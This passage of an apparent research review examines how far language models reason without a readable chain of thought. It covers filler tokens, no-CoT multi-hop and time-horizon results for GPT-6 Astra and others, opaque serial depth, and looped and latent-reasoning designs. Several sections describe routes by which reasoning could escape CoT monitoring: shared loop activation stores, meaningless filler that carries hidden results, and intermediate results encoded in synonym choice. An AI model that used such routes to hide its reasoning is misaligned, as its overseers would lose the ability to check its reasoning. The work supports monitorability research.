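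Scores on several tasks didn't change, but on most of these Astra had almost no room to improve. It already scored 99% or more on the lookup task, on causal reasoning and on a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The lookup task requires following a chain of steps, so a harder version would be a useful test of the theory.

On the strategy task, ten meaningless tokens lowered the model's score by 14.2 points, with an interval of 6.6 to 21.7. At 500 tokens, the interval included zero. These estimates are rough because the task has only 106 questions. The cause of the drop is unclear.

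### Separating a CoT's length from its content

These gains mean that a CoT may help partly because it is long. A page of rechecking could improve an answer even if the model doesn't use the page's content. The steps that Zhao and colleagues call decorative could also help in this way, because the researchers changed the numbers in a step but kept its token positions.

Comparing a real CoT with filler of equal length gives an estimate of how much length contributes. If a is accuracy under each condition, then

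share due to length = (a_filler − a_none) / (a_CoT − a_none)

| Model and task | No CoT | Filler | CoT | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham's model, AQuA | 28% | no gain | 43% | about 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition math | 45.2% | 51.0% | 90.6% | 13% |
| Pfau's small transformer, 2SUM | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% | 91% |

2SUM is an easier version of 3SUM in which the model counts pairs. The instructions for decoding the digits come only at the end of the question, so the model can't start work while reading and needs token positions after the question.

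The reasoning and the filler weren't equal in length for Opus 4.5, since it could use up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. But more filler probably wouldn't have helped, because counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%, slightly less than counting to 300.

Astra solves 77.1% of the competition problems without a CoT, so a CoT could add at most 22.9 points. Filler alone added 12.4 points, which is at least 54% of the gain from a CoT on those problems. Filler may help this much because Astra can almost solve many of these problems at once and needs only a little more parallel work. It should help much less on problems that need a long chain of steps, so the result doesn't show that Astra's CoTs are mostly padding in general.

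The estimate could be wrong in either direction. With dots, the model can use every position to work on the answer, while in a real CoT it also has to work out the next word, so filler may exaggerate what length contributes. Filler may also understate it, because models are trained on far more sentences than rows of dots and may do hidden work over ordinary text that they can't do over dots. Using the CoT from an unrelated question as filler would make the comparison fairer, since the text would look natural but contain nothing useful. Baherwani and colleagues suggest trying natural CoT text as filler in future work.

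## Answering hard questions with no written reasoning

Filler replaces the words of a CoT but keeps its token positions. Researchers can remove both by making a model answer immediately after the question. With no CoT, all the processing behind a correct answer is CoT-independent. The test shows how much a model can do without written reasoning, and that amount rose sharply in 2026.

### Two facts in one forward pass

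The simplest question that takes more than one step is a two-hop question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" The first hop goes from the song to John Lennon, whom researchers call the bridge entity, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. A model that reasons in writing can write "John Lennon" and read the name back, while one that has to answer immediately must identify Lennon in its earlier layers, with enough layers left to look up his wife.

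A right answer doesn't prove that the model did this. Many documents mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so the model may have learned to go straight from one to the other. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might say "United States" because it has often seen her name and the country's together, or because it is a common answer to such questions. The researchers left out questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training, but training sets are so large that nobody can be sure of finding every such case.

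Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They made up 693 trios such as Russ, Hay and Showing, where Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in the city of Showing. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts, which means they trained the finished models a little further. For 450 trios, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without a CoT, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts, and the researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions about these trios. No training text mentioned the first person in one of these 243 trios together with the city, so a model could only reach the city through the second person.

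All four models learned the separate facts and could combine them in a written chain of thought, but without one their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two open models, where the researchers could measure the probability of any answer, the correct city was hardly more likely than a city taken from another question.

The order in which the layers store the facts doesn't seem to explain this. A model can use one fact to look up another only if it stores the first in an earlier layer. If the facts had ended up in random layers, about half the pairs would have been in the right order by luck, and accuracy should have been around 50%. When Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama by training different layers on each kind of fact, accuracy stayed near chance. Training a middle layer to represent the bridge entity didn't help either, because the model learned to do this only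 for the trios it was trained on.

They guess that the model learns "Hay" separately as a word to produce and as a word to read, and that the internal form that suits one role doesn't suit the other. If so, writing the name down solves the problem because the model then receives "Hay" as ordinary input.

Llama did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weak evidence of two-hop reasoning, because seeing Russ and Showing together could teach the model to link them directly. The clearest success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented ones more than 99% of the time and the real ones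 about 65% of the time. It answered the two-hop questions correctly about 20% of the time, a little under a third of the roughly 65% it would have scored if it had always combined the facts it knew. Balesni and colleagues can't explain why Llama can sometimes combine a new fact with one it already knew, but not two new facts from separate documents.

Tests on invented facts may therefore understate what models can do with ordinary knowledge, and the models tested were mostly small. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests larger models on real facts. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Greenblatt linked facts that rarely appear together, and chose question types with so many possible answers that always guessing the most common one would score below 5%.

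| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include the benefit of filler. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it, and there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning got through. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

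Models are much better at recalling several facts in parallel than one after another. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7%. When Greenblatt asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, their scores fell to 36.0% and 7.3%. The extra step is a single lookup, but the model can't start it until it has the sum.

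Much of the difficulty seems to come from recalling facts from memory partway through a chain, as well as from the chain's length. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. With the tables, it only had to match text in one table to text in the next.

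### Measuring silent work in human time

Hops only measure questions that form a chain. To compare other kinds of task, researchers use the time a person would need. A model's *no-CoT time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time without writing any reasoning. The method comes from METR, which developed it for models that do reason in writing. Researchers record how often the model succeeds at tasks of different lengths and fit a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

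odds of success = (H / t)ᵏ

where t is the human time for a task, H is the horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds are 1, which is a 50% chance. If H is 4 minutes and k is 0.5, the odds are 2 for one-minute tasks, so the model solves two-thirds of them. For 16-minute tasks the odds are ½, so it solves a third.

*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, December 2025) applied this method to mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of the best models was doubling about every nine months. The human times were Opus 4.5's estimates of how long a typical competitor would take.

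In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff describe a much broader study, *Think Fast*, which they published with Greenblatt and others in June 2026. *Think Fast* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. GPT-5.5 had a no-CoT time horizon of about 3 minutes, and horizons had doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% interval 167 to 691).

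They also measured difficulty by how much an older model needs to write. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted each question eight times with a CoT, and they took the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. Without a CoT, GPT-5.5 could answer about half of the questions for which o3-mini needed 1,500 tokens, or a couple of pages of reasoning. GPT-5.5 didn't necessarily go through the same steps internally. It may have used a quicker method or recalled a fact that o3-mini had to work out.

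When models could reason in writing, their horizon on software tasks grew about twice as fast as without it, doubling every 182 days in METR's original data. The two trends were similar until GPT-4 and then separated. Ward and colleagues say they separated because most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap would be hard to explain if models had generally ignored what they wrote.

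The 3-minute figure is quite uncertain, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The main results use only tasks with short answers, because a model that writes code can reason in the comments. Only one of these tasks typically takes people more than half an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 did well on that task and on tasks of less than a minute, but badly on tasks of around five minutes. A curve that only falls as tasks get longer can't represent this pattern. A model also estimated many of the human times. When the researchers used only tasks with measured human times, the doubling time barely changed, at 349 days, but the interval widened to between 166 days and more than five years.

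Other errors could make the measured horizon too short. Models trained to reason at length rarely have to answer with just a number, so they may do worse at this than they could. Ward and colleagues therefore see the horizon as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that with reasoning switched off, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. Some of these tasks required the model to answer immediately with a number, so it couldn't have reasoned in the answer or in a tool call instead. In the same card, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates Astra's no-CoT horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned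 that Astra's figure might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the *Think Fast* researchers, reports Astra's results on 37 of their benchmarks. They told the model not to plan or check anything and to give its answer as the first token of its reply. The table shows its accuracy on some of the tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
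|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (patterns in coloured grids) | 28% | 92% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Predicting the results of code tests | 54% | 98% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Lookup over several steps | 63% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 64% | 89% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

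Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 points higher. Some of the gain may come from Astra's instructions, which were better than GPT-5.5's at getting the model to answer at once. Astra still did badly on sudoku and KenKen. Solving these usually means trying a number, following the consequences and going back if it fails, which takes many steps that depend on earlier ones.

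Astra's scores were almost too high to fit a horizon. It scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. For the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. The fitted curve was nearly flat, with a slope k of only 0.276. It implies that Astra would solve 80% of one-minute tasks, half of 2.5-hour tasks, and 27% of tasks that take a person 96 hours.

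The researchers didn't believe that Astra could solve such long tasks without writing anything, so they added ten invented benchmarks, with human times from 2 to 96 hours, and gave Astra a score of zero on all of them. This cut the fitted horizon from 2.5 hours to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. They chose ten to balance the ten that Astra had almost mastered, and pointed out that it already failed at many much shorter puzzles. An alternative fit, which left out the benchmarks on which Astra's success hardly varied between questions, gave 9.2 minutes, which they consider probably too low. Their overall estimate is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

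One commenter objected that the upper limit of 1 hour comes from assuming that Astra would solve none of the new tasks in the range of 2 to 4 hours, when it might well solve about half. The commenter concluded only that Astra's horizon is probably above 8 minutes, if it has a meaningful horizon at all. This seems right. A score of zero is believable for four-day tasks but not for two-hour tasks, where even the curve fitted to the assumed zeros gives Astra a 26% chance of success.

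The researchers also varied the number and length of the invented benchmarks. The median estimate was 1.6 hours with a single 32-hour benchmark and 13 minutes with twenty starting at 1 hour. The bottom of the interval moved much less and was between 6 and 13 minutes in every version, including the one with no invented benchmarks. So Astra's horizon is very likely at least twice the 3 minutes estimated for GPT-5.5, but nobody knows how much longer it is. The length of task that Astra completes 80% of the time was also fairly stable, at 60 seconds without the invented benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with them, so without a CoT it is reliable only on tasks of about a minute.

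If the researchers' best guess is right, progress has been much faster than they expected. *Think Fast* had forecast about 7 minutes by 2028 and about 25 by 2030.

A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. When the researchers fitted competition mathematics alone, the median estimate was 24 minutes (interval 17 to 41), consistent with the UK institute's 30.9 minutes. For KenKen puzzles, it was 15 seconds. Across the 16 benchmarks that allowed a usable fit, the typical horizon was 2 to 3 minutes, though this excludes every task that Astra had almost mastered.

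Questions that chain several facts together show Astra's limits more concretely. In a separate, less systematic test, a researcher wrote 24 new prompts and ran each one at least 20 times on both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model used any reasoning tokens. In one group of questions, the model had to identify the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The questions differed in how directly they identified the city.

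| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The researcher put Astra's limit at roughly 4 to 5 hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at 2 to 3. Astra is unlikely to have memorized the answers, because the questions were new, but it may have occasionally skipped a step. Astra may improve on Sol because it reportedly runs some of its layers more than once for each token.

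Someone who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in less than two minutes. Astra usually failed the last one, yet it can solve mathematics problems that take people far longer. The time a person needs is therefore a poor guide to how many dependent steps a model can take. A person may spend half an hour on work that a network can do in parallel or replace with memorized results, while a short question can consist entirely of steps that must be done in order.

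### Managing without a CoT and ignoring one

Astra can solve most of these mathematics problems without writing anything, but this doesn't establish that it ignores its CoT when it writes one. In the earlier notation f(q, c), a no-CoT test measures the probability of an answer with the CoT c left empty. A model ignores its CoT if f stays the same whatever c contains, and testing only an empty c can't show that. Ward and colleagues say that they measured how much reasoning models could do invisibly, not how much they actually do, and that some models write out reasoning they don't need.

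A model can be able to answer alone and still follow the text in front of it. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 2 9B did well on the anachronism questions without a CoT, yet a misleading CoT changed more than half of its answers. GPT-3.5, by contrast, often gave the right sum despite its own faulty working. (Gemma hadn't written the misleading CoT itself, so its result shows that the text can override what the model knows, not that its own text usually determines its answer.)

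A model may also leave work to the CoT that it could have done immediately. A no-CoT prompt forces it to give the answer in its first token, whereas a model writing a CoT might calculate each part only when it writes that part down. But the extra tokens in a CoT, like filler tokens, may also let the model do more silent work than it could with no text at all. The no-CoT horizon is therefore an imperfect guide to how much silent work a model does while writing.

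Failure without a CoT is more informative than success. If a model can solve a problem only when it writes a CoT, something about the CoT must have helped. Suppose a model solves a share *a* of the problems without a CoT and a share *b* with one. It must then have solved at least a share *b* − *a* only with a CoT. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a CoT doubled Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems, so the model needed the CoT for at least half of the problems it solved with one. Filler gave only a small part of that gain, so for most of these problems the CoT did something that filler couldn't.

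Astra solves more than three-quarters of such problems without writing out any reasoning, so this argument can apply to less than a quarter of them. As models get better at answering this way, we can learn about fewer of their answers from this test, because they will need no written reasoning for more of the questions, as with the one about the language of Paris.

How much a model writes when it is free to choose is more direct evidence about its normal behaviour. OpenAI found that at medium reasoning effort, Astra's CoTs were substantially shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol and more often empty or nearly empty. This suggests that Astra has less need and less tendency to put its reasoning into words. An answer can't depend on an empty CoT, so Astra does use some of its ability to reason without writing in ordinary operation.

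However, a model may still rely on a short CoT. If it writes down only the steps it can't do silently, its answer may depend on nearly every line. OpenAI found that, on harder problems, Astra doesn't seem able to hide the reasoning a task requires.

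## Models that loop through their layers before writing

In an ordinary transformer, attention in layer 10 can read what layer 9 computed at earlier positions, but not what layer 50 computed there. A result that first appears in layer 50 can therefore reach layer 10 only if the model writes it as a token and receives that token as input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued from this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model has to put some of its reasoning into the CoT when a task has enough dependent steps.

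A model has to write down intermediate results when a problem needs more sequential steps than fit in one forward pass, but it may have to write very few. The number depends on how many steps fit between one token and the next. Suppose a problem is a chain of 30 sums, each of which needs the previous result, and a network with 60 layers spends four layers on each sum. One forward pass has room for 15 sums, so the model can't answer at once. But it can write down the fifteenth result and do the other 15 sums in the next forward pass. One intermediate result then appears in the CoT, and the other 28 stay hidden.

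### Counting the steps between tokens

The number of layers is an awkward unit because designs differ in what a layer contains. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations instead. It treats a network as a circuit in which each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. Running more operations in parallel doesn't lengthen that path, so depth measures only sequential work.

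Many different circuits can compute the same function f, so the definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (longest path in C)

Only circuits of a reasonable size qualify, because otherwise a huge table that stores an output for every possible input would make any network look shallow.

The researchers then mark the points in the computation that a person can read, such as the prompt and each sampled token. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between any readable point and the readable points that feed into it. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass, however many tokens the model writes.

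The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit replaces negative results with zero.

| Layer | Multiply by weights | Add up four products | Replace negatives | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | none needed | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | none needed | 3 |

Adding four products takes two steps because the gates add them in pairs, then add the two sums. The total is 9, whereas counting layers would give 3.

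Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, with T as the length of the text in tokens.

| Model | Steps | At the longest text the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to 20 steps, so a longer CoT barely deepens the hidden computation. This agrees with the earlier result that filler tokens add width but hardly any depth.

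All of these figures are upper bounds. Any circuit that computes the same thing as the network gives a bound, but nobody knows how to find the shallowest such circuit, which could be much shallower. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that produces a bound in seconds from a model's design, though its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the ones they worked out by hand. They ran it on a sketch of a mixture-of-experts model, a design that activates only some of its parameters for each token. The program gave this model, with 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters active, a bound of 4,096 steps, compared with 11,268 for the smaller Gemma 3 12B.

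The count depends heavily on which points someone calls readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text at a given point, or asking whether training pushed the text towards human language. They admit that both leave a lot to judgement. They also note that readable text is a snapshot of the computation and needn't explain it. A text diffusion model, which writes a whole passage at once and revises it repeatedly, has the depth of a single pass if every draft counts as readable, but the drafts might not show why one turned into the next.

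Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tries to remove the judgement with a rule about how the model learned to produce its tokens. A token counts as a readable point if the model first learned to produce such tokens by imitating human media (text, code, even images), training added no new kinds of output, and nobody modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Later training with rewards doesn't disqualify them, even if it makes the CoT illegible in practice. The resulting measure, *NLS depth*, therefore describes what the architecture allows, not whether a particular CoT makes sense.

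Redwood gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

D is the length of the list of activations at each position, and both logarithms are rounded up. For 60 layers, 8,192 activations and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and the figure for open models has not risen much in recent years. Developers have instead added sequential computation by having models write more.

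DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high figure on this measure because of some sequential operations that do very little computing, which Redwood considers a flaw in its definition of the measure. Kimi-K3 also gets a high figure for its number of layers, but Redwood thinks its extra depth is real. Kimi-K3 uses Gated DeltaNets, layers that pass a running state from each token to the next.

### Running the same layers again

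A developer can make a network deeper without adding parameters by running the same layers several times for each token. This is called *recurrent depth*, and a network that uses it is a looped transformer. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. Its activations pass through all 22 layers, then return to layer 1 and go through them again, which gives 44 layers of processing from the weights of 22. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for a total of 192.

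Other designs let the number of loops vary. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model with two opening layers, four shared layers and two closing layers. The user can choose how many times the shared layers run. With 64 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 layers.

Looping multiplies the number of steps. Under Redwood's formula, the 60-layer network above would go from 5,160 steps to 10,320 if it ran every layer twice. But a looped model isn't always deeper than an ordinary one. If a developer replaces 120 layers with 60 that run twice, the depth stays the same and only the number of parameters falls.

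More loops seem to help with tasks that need depth. Raschka reports that the 3.5-billion-parameter model stopped improving at HellaSwag, a text-completion test, after about eight loops, but kept improving at school mathematics and programming. In another experiment he describes, looping barely changed how much information a model could memorize but improved its results on multi-step math problems.

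Looping might also help with questions that require combining several facts. An ordinary transformer that finds the name "John Lennon" in layer 40 can't use a fact about him stored in layer 10, but a looped one can use it on its second pass. Looping may not be enough, since Llama still couldn't combine its newly learned facts when Balesni and colleagues put them in the right layers.

### When loops share stored activations

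A limit on loops per token limits the hidden steps only if the model stores each loop's results separately. Looped models normally do this, so attention in each loop reads the activations that the same loop computed at earlier tokens. These activations never carry information from a late loop to an early one, so the number of layers still limits the hidden steps, with each layer counted once per loop.

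Separate stores for each loop take a lot of memory, and a developer can save some by letting loops share slots. The recurrent-depth paper of 2025 describes one such scheme. If a model runs ten loops but has only five slots for each token, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on up to loop 10. When the model processes the next token, its first loop reads the previous token's first slot, which now holds the result from loop 6.

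That result has now moved from a late loop to an early one without anyone being able to read it. The next token can build on it for five more loops, store the outcome in the same slot, and pass it on again. If the loop contains L layers and runs r times with b slots, where r is a multiple of b, then after k earlier tokens the longest hidden chain is about

L × (r + k × (r − b)) layers

A model with four layers, ten loops and five slots can run a chain of 40 layers on one token alone. Each earlier token can add r − b = 5 loops, so after 1,000 tokens the chain can be 4 × (10 + 5,000) = 20,040 layers long. With ten slots, r − b is zero and the chain stays at 40 layers.

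In such a model, the text would only have to be long and could consist of dots. The activations stored at the dots' positions would carry intermediate results forward, so this filler could support long sequential reasoning, all of it CoT-independent.

This shows only that a path exists, and a model would still have to learn to use it. Sharing can also hurt performance. When Nanbeige's developers let the two passes share their stored activations, the memory needed halved but the model did worse, so they released the version with separate stores.

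### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Just before Astra came out in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used recurrent depth and would therefore reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, also said that part of the model loops.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied publicly that the "depth of the computation graph" of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues also said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If that paraphrase is accurate, they confirmed that Astra loops to some extent. But Pachocki doesn't mention loops in his public reply, which Raschka quotes at length. Raschka thinks Astra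 very likely uses loops but treats the report as unconfirmed, because a network could also reach twice GPT-4's depth with twice as many ordinary layers.

Pachocki's figure rules out dozens of loops over a full-sized network for each token, but it doesn't clearly rule out the shared activation stores described above. If OpenAI measured the depth of the computation behind a single token, a model with shared stores could stay within his figure and still build up a much longer hidden chain over a page of text. OpenAI hasn't said which depth it measured or how Astra stores its activations, and there is no direct evidence that Astra shares them between loops.

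One informal test was meant to detect such a chain from outside. Its prompts listed simple assignments, such as b = b − d, each followed by a comment with a blank for the new value. The model had to keep track of the values while it read and then reply with one number. Astra could handle lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, and about seven times as long as GPT-4. Some of that lead came from statistical shortcuts, but Astra still led the other models about threefold on new versions of the task that made shortcuts harder.

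Factors of three or seven, though larger than two, don't mean that Astra has a hidden channel. A better-trained model may use fewer layers for each step. Some of these lists also need less depth than they seem to. One version used only swaps between variables, and any series of swaps is equivalent to a single rearrangement. A model can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes six rounds for 64 swaps. The test does show that a network's depth is a poor guide to how long a calculation the model can do without writing out the steps.

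### Why a looped model can still write a chain of thought

A looped transformer that reasons in text produces a readable CoT as well as a final answer, so Kahn's article is wrong about such models when it describes the final answer as the only readable output. The loops run before each token, including each token of the CoT. The model can therefore do more computation before writing each word of its reasoning, but it still writes the reasoning and reads it back. The 3.5-billion-parameter model can reason this way, and the system card for Astra reports many findings about Astra's CoTs.

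A model that does more work per token may need fewer tokens. Raschka accepts this but doubts that looping explains much of the change in Astra, since more capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, whatever their architecture. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens to reach similar results, and nobody infers that Sol hides its reasoning.

The experiment closest to this question used a different kind of recurrence. The *full-bandwidth transformer*, from August 2026, blends the last layer's activations at one token into the input for the next, alongside the token itself. A 1-billion-parameter model with this design wrote shorter reasoning on MATH-500 and did at least as well. The effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. They also didn't check whether adding ordinary layers would have shortened the reasoning just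 as much, so it is unclear whether recurrence itself was the cause.

OpenAI reports in its system card that Astra has more control over its own CoT than earlier models do, and that this control increased during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture aren't responsible. It found that the control increased along with what Astra can do with no CoT. The two could well be connected, because a model that can hold partial results internally doesn't have to write them down to get the answer, which leaves it freer to write something else.

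The denial covers only control over the CoT, not the ability to reason without one. In November 2026, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers treated the two separately in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a CoT, as does a base model that predicts text better. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase control over the CoT. So architecture may have contributed to Astra's results on immediate answers even if it had nothing to do with the change in control. Redwood Research says the cause of the shift in Astra's CoTs is unclear and that greater depth could be a significant part of it. Outsiders can't tell how large a part, because there is no public description of the architecture and no version of Astra trained without the supposed loops.

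Looping gives a model extra layers for working on the question without using the text, for choosing what to write, and for drawing conclusions from what it has already written. The added depth therefore doesn't favour hidden reasoning over written reasoning.

### Models built to reason in activations

Some research models replace the written steps. The best known is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Coconut feeds the activations from its last layer back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would sample a token. It does this for several *latent steps*, then writes its answer in ordinary text. CODI, a related method from 2025, trains one model to reason both in writing and in latent steps. The training also encourages the activations just before the answer to be similar in the two cases.

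A latent step runs the model through its layers again, just as writing a token does. In a network with 60 layers, six latent steps followed by an answer allow a chain of 60 × 7 = 420 layers, the same as with six written tokens. But the latent steps produce no text to read, so all 420 layers are opaque.

A latent step also preserves far more of what the model has computed than a written token does. The mixture-of-experts sketch above has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most about 17 bits of information. Its last layer holds 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each can store up to 32,768 bits. Sampling discards nearly all of that and commits the model to one token, while a latent step can keep several possibilities open.

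Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare how depth grows in several designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, T is the length of the text, D is the number of activations at each position, and k is the number of latent steps. The table omits constant factors. The row for loops follows from Redwood's rule.

| Design | Growth of the longest opaque chain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
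| Transformer looped r times, separate stores | r × L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers in place of attention | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer with latent steps | k × L × (log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory of activations that the model can rewrite | No limit in these terms |

In the last row, the most extreme case, a model can extend a hidden chain of reasoning indefinitely by saving its activations, reading them back in a later conversation, working on them further and saving the result.

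The row for latent steps assumes that nobody can read them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this open, since the logit lens might translate a latent step into something like a token. If that translation were reliable enough, each step would count as readable and the depth would fall back to that of one pass. Coconut's depth by their measure therefore depends partly on how good the available decoding tools are. Redwood Research never counts such steps as readable, because they aren't tokens the model learned from human media, so by its measure Coconut's depth depends only on the model's design.

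Even in Coconut, the answer may not depend on the latent steps. Attention at the answer can still read the stored activations of the question, so information can again reach the answer either directly from the question or through the intermediate steps, which are vectors here instead of words. An experimenter can't introduce a wrong number into a vector by editing text, but can overwrite the vector with one from the same step of another problem. If the answer then follows the other problem, the step carried information that affected the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not have used the step, or it may have had the same information elsewhere, as with the language of Paris. Overwriting one step also changes every later step that depends on it, so to test whether the step affects the answer directly, the experimenter would have to restore the later steps to their original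 values. Researchers separate direct and indirect effects in the same way when they study written reasoning.

CODI's training rewards the model when its activations just before the answer resemble those it has after reasoning in writing. It doesn't require the latent steps to follow the written ones in order, or to contribute at all if the model can produce the right activations directly from the question.

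### What a limit on depth can and can't establish

Most computer scientists believe that shallow circuits cannot solve certain problems in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. If most computer scientists are right, a model of fixed depth must write something down to solve large enough versions of this problem reliably, and its answers must depend on what it writes.

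The limit is much less informative about a particular question of ordinary size. Several thousand elementary operations are hard to convert into steps of reasoning, because recalling one fact or doing one sum may take hundreds of them. If Pachocki's figure is right, GPT-4 and Astra have fairly similar depths, yet GPT-4 answered only about 10% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, while Astra can often get through four hops without writing. Models with similar limits can therefore do very different amounts of hidden reasoning, and most of the difference between these two must come from how they learned to use their layers.

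The measure also ignores parallel work, which can be enough by itself to answer an easy question or add up several recalled facts. And when a problem does require a model to write, the limit doesn't determine what the model must write. In the chain of 30 sums, the model needs to get one intermediate result into its CoT. Either stating that result plainly in the middle of a page of irrelevant remarks or encoding it in the choice between two synonyms at several points would be enough.
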